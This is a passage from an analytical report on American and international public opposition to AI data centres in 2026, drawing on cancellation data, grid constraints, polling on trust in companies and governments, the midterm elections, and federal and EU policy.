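The Relae figure is a better measure of outright defeat. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of its 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five. In the same quarter of 2025, community opposition stopped seven projects. Relae's $64 billion matches the older Data Center Watch total only by coincidence. McGuireWoods also gives $64 billion as the value of projects that local bans had blocked or delayed by August 2026, but it probably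 took the figure from the Data Center Watch report, which predates most of those bans.

The dollar values of cancelled projects overstate what the country loses, because developers have reason to inflate the values they announce and a company refused in one county may build in another. Electrical capacity is a more reliable measure. The 25 cancelled projects in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* would have used 4.7 gigawatts. Customers in North America took up a record 25 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the first half of 2026 alone, according to figures from the property firm JLL reported by Data Center World.

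### Whether the grid holds up more than protest does

Clark and Halsey of the California Institute of Technology argued in February 2026 that local approval was a minor concern for the largest operators, because those companies prefer to expand existing sites and their main obstacle is connecting to the grid. In their view, local opposition mostly hurts smaller companies looking for new sites, and even they can often go elsewhere.

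Other evidence from the first half of the year supports them. The news site CIO Dive reported that power and electrical equipment were the main cause of construction delays. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), the research firm Sightline found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, but its database listed only nine cancellations.

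*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) makes a stronger version of the argument. It comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts to technology companies and investors. Over six months in which reports of cancellations multiplied, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 by about 1%, and its forecast for colocation facilities by less than 5%. The cancelled projects were mostly announcements with no equipment on order, no agreement to connect to the grid and no chance of opening in 2026. Maine, whose moratorium made national headlines, had less than 5 megawatts planned.

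SemiAnalysis describes one advanced project that opponents helped delay, a New Mexico campus that Oracle plans to use. Its developers applied for permits for two on-site gas plants. State regulators received about 7,155 comments, ordered a public hearing and postponed their decision. The developers switched to fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. The state's land office refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators then opened a full review. Oracle had told investors to expect the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now does not expect it to have power until 2029.

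This case makes it harder to separate the effects of the grid from those of protest. A company that generates its own power avoids the queue for a grid connection and, if it keeps the promises in the White House pledge, spares other customers the cost. But it needs permits for power plants and pipelines, which give opponents more decisions to contest. The Texas pause also made connecting to the grid a political decision.

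Both analyses came out before the number of local limits passed 500 and before New York and Texas acted. A data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to completion, so a ban passed in 2026 might not reduce the supply of computing until about 2030, too late to affect a forecast for the end of 2026.

Meanwhile, work started on $84.1 billion of American data centres between January and July, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to *September 2026 Data Center Report* (Guckes and Bell, 2026). July accounted for only $2.7 billion, well below the monthly average, but one campus can cost more than $10 billion, so a single low month is weak evidence of a slowdown. Worldwide, companies proposed 84 new data centres of more than 100 megawatts each in the first half of the year, and Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) describes the number of proposals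 as still at historic levels. Morgan Stanley analysts nonetheless wrote in the spring that public pushback was "emerging as a binding constraint", according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*.

### Salience and the thermostat

Governments respond more readily to public opinion when an issue is salient, meaning that people give it a lot of weight compared with other issues. Someone can want strict rules on AI and still vote based on the cost of living.

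A simple calculation shows why this favours local opponents. Suppose AI is a priority for 16% of voters nationally, the share Navigator found in September, one in ten of them would switch candidates over it, and those who switch split two to one in favour of stricter rules. A candidate who promises them gains 0.16 × 0.10 × (⅔ − ⅓), or about half a percentage point. Now suppose a proposed data centre is a priority for 60% of voters in a town, three in ten of them would switch, and those who switch split three to one against the project. The candidate who opposes it gains 0.60 × 0.30 × (¾ − ¼), or 9 points. Apart from the 16%, the numbers are invented, but they show how an issue that barely affects a national race can decide a council seat.

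The political scientist Christopher Wlezien described how opinion and policy affect each other in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). When pollsters ask whether the government does too much or too little, he argued, people compare what they want with what they think they have:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the level of policy the public would like, P is the current level, and R is the public's demand for more. A thermostat works the same way, turning on the heat when a room is colder than its setting and turning it off when the room is warm enough. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence and social spending, where fewer people wanted more spending after it rose.

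In a responsive democracy, politicians also act on the demand. If policy moves each year by some fraction b of the gap, then:

change in P = b × R

Suppose the public wants regulation at 60 on a 100-point scale and current policy is at 20. If policy closes a quarter of the gap each year (b = 0.25), it reaches 43 after three years, and the demand for more regulation falls from 40 to 17. If b is 0.02, policy reaches only 22. Salience should raise b, because politicians expect voters to punish them for ignoring issues they care about. It should also make people more likely to notice when policy has changed.

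Public support for AI regulation seems to carry little political weight. About two-thirds of Americans in Annenberg's summer survey said the government did too little to regulate AI, but Congress has yet to pass strong legislation. Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance in early 2026. That weight may be growing, since AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

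The thermostat model partly fits opinion on data centres. Opposition rose as construction nearly tripled and the White House promoted it, as the model predicts if people wanted less building than they were getting. But news coverage of electricity bills could have had the same effect. The model also predicts that opposition will ease in places that adopt limits, but most of those limits are only months old. A pollster could test this by asking the same question in places with and without a moratorium, before and after the moratoriums began.

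Party loyalty fits the model less well. If everyone responded to the same policy, Democrats' and Republicans' views should have moved in the same direction since 2024, but their confidence in AI moved in opposite directions in the Rutgers surveys. Those questions were not about rules, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many people respond to who is in charge of AI policy as well as to its content.

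### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), found that AI was a newly prominent issue and that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said technology executives would face a large number of subpoenas, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*.

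AI was a prominent election issue but did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his Senate campaign, called his opponent Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and won. But Democrats also won in many places where nobody ran on data centres, so his victory doesn't show that the issue decided the race. The Daily Yonder, a rural news site, found that local data centres had mixed effects on how rural counties voted.

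Both sides of the argument over AI rules spent heavily. AI companies were putting tens of millions of dollars into campaigns by June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds* (2026). Leading the Future, a group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. Public First Action is separate from the polling firm Public First.

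Transformer found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, which is some evidence that money could not overcome public opinion. But in a landslide, a group's record depends partly on how many Democrats it backed, and campaign groups often support candidates who were likely to win anyway.

### Washington

The federal government has mostly tried to speed up construction. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for faster permits and looser environmental rules for data centres, and for building them on federal land. Clark and Halsey report that the US Navy has since invited bids for data centres on its bases. Building there would leave developers less exposed to hostile county boards.

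In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause new construction nationwide. Lawfare, a legal publication, contrasts it with President Trump's deal with technology companies over electricity costs, which the White House also included in its proposals for national AI legislation. Both measures respond to the same anger, but the deal would let construction continue and try to reduce its cost to neighbours. A narrower bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, has made it out of committee.

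Some senior House Democrats, including Jim McGovern, their top member on the committee that controls which bills reach a vote, called for a national moratorium after the election. It is still unlikely to become law before 2029, because Trump could veto it and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Building unions would probably also resist. The head of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union said New York's pause "kills good-paying union jobs". Legislation on electricity costs has a better chance, because members of both parties campaigned on utility bills and it would let construction continue.

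### A case where the law loosened

The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets credit. Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

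The delay did not come from public demand. In a Eurobarometer survey from spring 2024, 84% of people in the EU said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency. Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 survey found high support for regulating AI in Germany, the only EU country it covered. Neither survey asked about postponement, and someone who wants careful rules might accept a delay to get them right. The EU said it postponed the rules because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. Companies had also lobbied for more time.

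The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. One plausible explanation for the difference is that almost everyone can understand the harm of a fake nude photograph, while few people know when a company's duty to document its hiring software begins. Another is cost, because banning the apps threatens few legitimate businesses, whereas the high-risk rules affect thousands.

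### Whether limits on buildings become rules for AI

A town can refuse a building but has no say in how a company trains or sells an AI model. The 41 measures in November dealt with land, size, voter approval and money, not with AI itself. State laws on data centres mostly cover power, water, taxes and consent, so a developer could satisfy all of them and still use the building for any kind of AI.

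The main state laws on advanced AI came from a different effort than the opposition to data centres. California in September 2025 and New York that December passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Only a few months earlier, voters in Heatmap's poll had been evenly split on local data centres. The two issues also draw different coalitions. Building unions want the construction work, and environmental groups care more about power and water than about how models behave. Anthropic funds candidates who favour AI safeguards but relies on a growing number of data centres.

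The Trump administration has also treated AI rules and data centres differently. In December 2025 the president ordered his staff to draft a federal law that would override many state rules on AI but leave alone state laws on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reform. If Congress passed such a law, people who want to restrain AI would have fewer ways to do so through state rules but could still oppose data centres.

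Opposition to data centres could still lead to rules for AI by giving politicians something to bargain with. The moratorium bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would lift the pause only after Congress passed protections covering AI product safety, workers' jobs and the sharing of AI's gains. Companies that need sites would then have a reason to accept regulation. Fewer voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted to keep out a data centre if it came with safety rules, which suggests that some of the public would accept the exchange. But a developer who offered cheaper electricity might win over as many people without accepting any rules on AI, and the bills that have advanced so far are about electricity.

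## Trust in companies and governments, and how countries differ

A bargain in which people accept data centres in exchange for rules on AI would satisfy them only if they expected companies to keep their word and governments to enforce the rules. Polls from 2026 suggest that most Americans expect neither. People in several other countries trust their governments far more and also view data centres much more favourably.

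### How distrust could feed itself

Distrust of AI companies could reinforce itself. People who distrust the companies discount their claims about benefits, so real benefits do less to improve opinion. Each failed promise confirms the distrust, and people discount the next promise even more.

A simple calculation shows how large the discount can be. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 30% chance that a proposed data centre would lower property taxes, and the developer then announces that it will. The resident assumes that the developer would certainly say so if it were true, and would say so with probability f if it were false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in response to evidence, the resident's new belief is:

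0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × f)

A resident who trusts the developer might set f at 0.2, which raises the belief from 30% to 68%. A resident who thinks developers will say anything might set f at 0.9, which raises it only to 32%. The second resident's doubt is reasonable, because an announcement that a company would make anyway carries little information. If taxes don't fall, both residents will raise f, and the next promise will persuade them less.

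The loop should matter less for benefits people can check themselves, such as a chatbot's help with a letter, than for those they have to take someone's word for, such as a shorter drug trial or a lower tax rate.

Edelman, a communications firm that publishes an annual survey of trust, polled people in Brazil, China, Germany, Britain and the United States in 2025. In the three richer countries, people who trusted AI tended to embrace it and people who distrusted it tended to reject it, Fortune (2025) reports. This is a correlation, and people may distrust AI because they already dislike it for other reasons. The poll also measured trust in AI rather than in the companies.

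The evidence for the second step is weaker. Few residents of Loudoun County credited data centres with its lower tax rate, but rising home values could have hidden the benefit even from trusting residents. A direct test would randomly assign people to hear about the same benefit from either a company or a neutral source. Brodeur and colleagues varied the messenger but did not include a company.

There is no good evidence yet for the third step, because it is too soon to know whether the companies will keep their 2026 pledges to pay for their power. The industry sees that public trust is a problem. Jarrett Catlin, a policy adviser at the trade group TechNet, said that the largest companies want to honour their commitments on power and water, and asked what it would take for people to believe that "promises made are going to be promises kept", according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’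 least favored development, poll finds*.

### American trust in 2026

Gallup and Bentley University survey Americans about business and AI every year. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports the 2026 results, from interviews with 3,270 adults between 4 and 11 May. The table gives the largest changes.

| Share of US adults | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 31% | 39% |
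| The same, ages 18–29 | 36% | 47% |
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% | 27% |
| The same, ages 18–29 | 30% | 20% |
| The same, Republicans | 41% | 35% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years | 73% | 79% |
| The same, ages 18–29 | 62% | 75% |

If the 2025 sample was about as large, the 8-point rise in the share who see more harm than good is too large to be chance, while the 4-point fall in trust is only slightly larger than chance would be likely to produce. The evidence of a fall is stronger among young adults, whose trust fell by 10 points. If they made up a fifth of each sample, a change of more than about 6 points would be unlikely to be chance. The share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

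These changes partly undo an earlier recovery. In 2023, 40% of Americans said AI did more harm than good, about the same share as in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years before it fell, and is still somewhat above its 2023 and 2024 levels. The loop can't have been driving trust steadily down while trust was rising, so something else must also matter. Worry about jobs is a plausible candidate, because young adults also changed most on that question.

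52% of Americans told Gallup that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and only 9% said it does more good. The "equal" option probably drew many people who lean towards a positive view of AI, since 34% in Quinnipiac University's March poll expected AI to do more good than harm in day-to-day life.

Distrust also extends beyond AI. 41% of Americans trust businesses to act in society's best interest, and 80% think businesses have raised prices more than they needed to. The share who don't trust the federal government to act in society's interest rose from 69% in 2025 to 74%, according to Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026). An AI company that promises to lower bills is therefore speaking to people who already expect companies to overcharge them.

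A week after Gallup's interviews began, CBS News (2026) asked whether US government policy would ensure that AI is used appropriately. Forty-seven per cent said it probably would not and 20% said it certainly would not. Eighty per cent of Democrats and 76% of independents doubted it, compared with 47% of Republicans, so part of the doubt is probably about the party in power. People who doubted government policy were also especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

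Views of the companies' motives were more mixed than the distrust suggests. Although 78% thought AI companies wanted more power for themselves, 71% thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% thought they were trying to make tasks easier for people. At least 49% must have thought the companies wanted both power and scientific and medical advances (78 + 71 − 100). Many Americans therefore seem to accept that the companies are pursuing real benefits, but to have doubts about how the companies will behave and, as other polls have found, about who will gain.

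The two surveys had different results for young people. Adults under 30 were the most distrustful group in Gallup's survey, but in the CBS poll 61% of them doubted government policy, compared with 73% of people aged 45 to 64. Gallup's question was about businesses, while the CBS question was about government. The samples also differ, because YouGov, which ran the CBS poll, recruits volunteers. Bogus respondents may therefore have distorted its results for young adults. Careless answers would pull a group's results towards the middle, and under-30s were closer to 50% than respondents overall on three of the four questions about motives.

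### Trust and data centres abroad

Americans have unusually low trust in their government to regulate AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The share was 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 73% in Malaysia, but only 32% in Japan and 31% in the United States, the lowest of the 30.

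Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) gives a less extreme figure for Americans, with 44% trusting the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% not trusting it to. Across 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to do so, Futurism reports. Americans were below average in both surveys, although the size of the gap depends on the question and the sample.

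Public First asked about data centres in a 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, according to GZERO Media. Support for building more AI data centres was lowest in the United States (26%) and highest in Nigeria (74%), according to TechInformed. Vietnam and Indonesia were also among the most favourable countries. The table compares the published results with two measures of trust. The second, from Edelman (2026), is the average of the percentages of people who trust business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations.

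| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI (Ipsos) | Average trust in four institutions (Edelman) | Support more AI data centres (Public First) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Not surveyed | 72% | 74% |
| India | 65% | 74% | 65% |
| Germany | 49% | 44% | About 30% |
| France | 42% | 42% | About 30% |
| Britain | 39% | 44% | About 30% |
| United States | 31% | 47% | 26% |

Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls the opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". The European figures make that doubtful, because the survey covered about 1,200 people per country and a 4-point difference between the United States and any one European country could be due to chance. TechInformed puts European support at roughly a third, which would make the gap slightly wider. Support varied more by party than by nationality. Among Trump voters, 37% supported more data centres,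 more than in Britain, Germany or France, while under a quarter of Harris voters did, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans really don't want new AI data centers, poll suggests* (2026).

Britons also have a poor opinion of AI itself. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that 62% were nervous about products that use AI, against an average of 50% across 32 countries, and only 29% were excited, down 8 points in a year. The share who thought such products had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, and 35% felt that AI had profoundly changed their daily lives. Ipsos suggests that people think AI is not living up to the hype. This fits Nadella's warning about visible returns, although Ipsos did not test that explanation.

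Most Britons have no mental picture of a data centre, according to the polling firm Focaldata. It tested eight arguments for building more. Jobs, tax revenue, national control over data and the security of health-service records each persuaded about half the public. Arguments about winning the AI race persuaded fewer than two in five. Because Focaldata asked people how much each argument increased their support, the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

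In Ireland, 49% trusted the government to regulate AI, 10 points more than in Britain. Ireland was also one of the few countries where more people prioritised protecting industries through regulation (52%) than advancing science and medicine through AI (48%). India was another, with 54% for regulation, so people can want strict rules and still welcome data centres. Irish opinion on data centres would be especially useful because they use about a fifth of the country's electricity, but Public First did not survey Ireland.

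China was also missing from Public First's survey, and the AI Index gives no Chinese figure for trust in government regulation. The other evidence is very favourable to AI. China was one of the two most excited countries in the 2025 Ipsos survey, and 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI would save them time, compared with 56% worldwide. Its average trust in institutions was 80%, tied with the United Arab Emirates for the highest on Edelman's list. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in technology companies rose in China while it fell by 3 points worldwide. However, people in China may hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust the authorities.

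### Why the biggest spender is among the least favourable

High spending does not always produce hostility. Chinese companies spend more on AI infrastructure than those of any country except the United States, yet the Chinese public is not hostile. Trust in institutions looks like a better explanation. Across the six countries in the table, the correlation between Edelman's measure of trust and support for data centres is 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But this mostly reflects the difference between two favourable developing countries and four sceptical rich ones. Among the four rich countries, the correlation is −0.89, because Americans have the most trust on Edelman's measure but support data centres least. On Ipsos's question about regulating AI, Americans rank last in trust as well, so whether trust explains support for data centres depends on which kind of trust researchers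 measure.

American opinion has also changed too fast for a lasting national trait to explain it. In Change Research's polls, support for building data centres across the country fell from 65%, the same share Public First later found in India, to 36% in 13 months. Exposure to data centres, or to arguments about them, could explain the drop, because construction, electricity bills and news coverage all grew over those months. But it does not explain why Britons, who have seen far less construction, are almost as unfavourable.

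Support for data centres partly follows economic growth. It is high in India and Vietnam, which are growing quickly, and people there may associate new buildings with rising incomes. But Nigeria, the most favourable country, has grown much more slowly than either, and the United States is no keener on data centres than Germany despite growing faster. Expectations may matter more than past growth. The countries most excited about AI tend to be those where most people think it will help the economy, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*.

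People in emerging economies also use AI more, trust it more and report more benefits from it, according to a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that these differences remained after controlling for age and education. The survey is the best international support for Nadella's claim, but people who trust AI may also be quicker to notice benefits or credit AI for them.

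Some of the enthusiasm in poorer countries probably comes from who answers online surveys. More than 80% of Indian employees in the Melbourne survey said they regularly used AI at work. Yet Pew Research Center, which aims for samples that represent each country's whole adult population, found that only 14% of Indian adults had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half in the United States. The Melbourne researchers acknowledge that their Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians overall.

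Public First ran its American polls online, and if it did the same in Nigeria, the 74% support it found for data centres there may apply only to Nigerians who are online. If they were 40% of adults, national support could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%, depending on the views of the other 60%. But online sampling can't explain the difference between Singapore and Japan, where nearly everyone uses the internet, or the low support in the United States.

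Cross-country correlations can't settle which of these explanations is right. Poorer countries in these surveys tend to have younger populations, more trust, less representative online samples, and fewer data centres, so any of these traits will correlate with support. A pattern across countries also may not hold among people within a country. In the United States, Republicans trust government policy on AI more than Democrats do and are more favourable to data centres, but party loyalty could explain both.

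Repeating the survey in the same countries would be more informative. If exposure to data centres caused the fall in American support, support in India should also fall as companies build more of them there, even if Indians' trust in their government stays the same.
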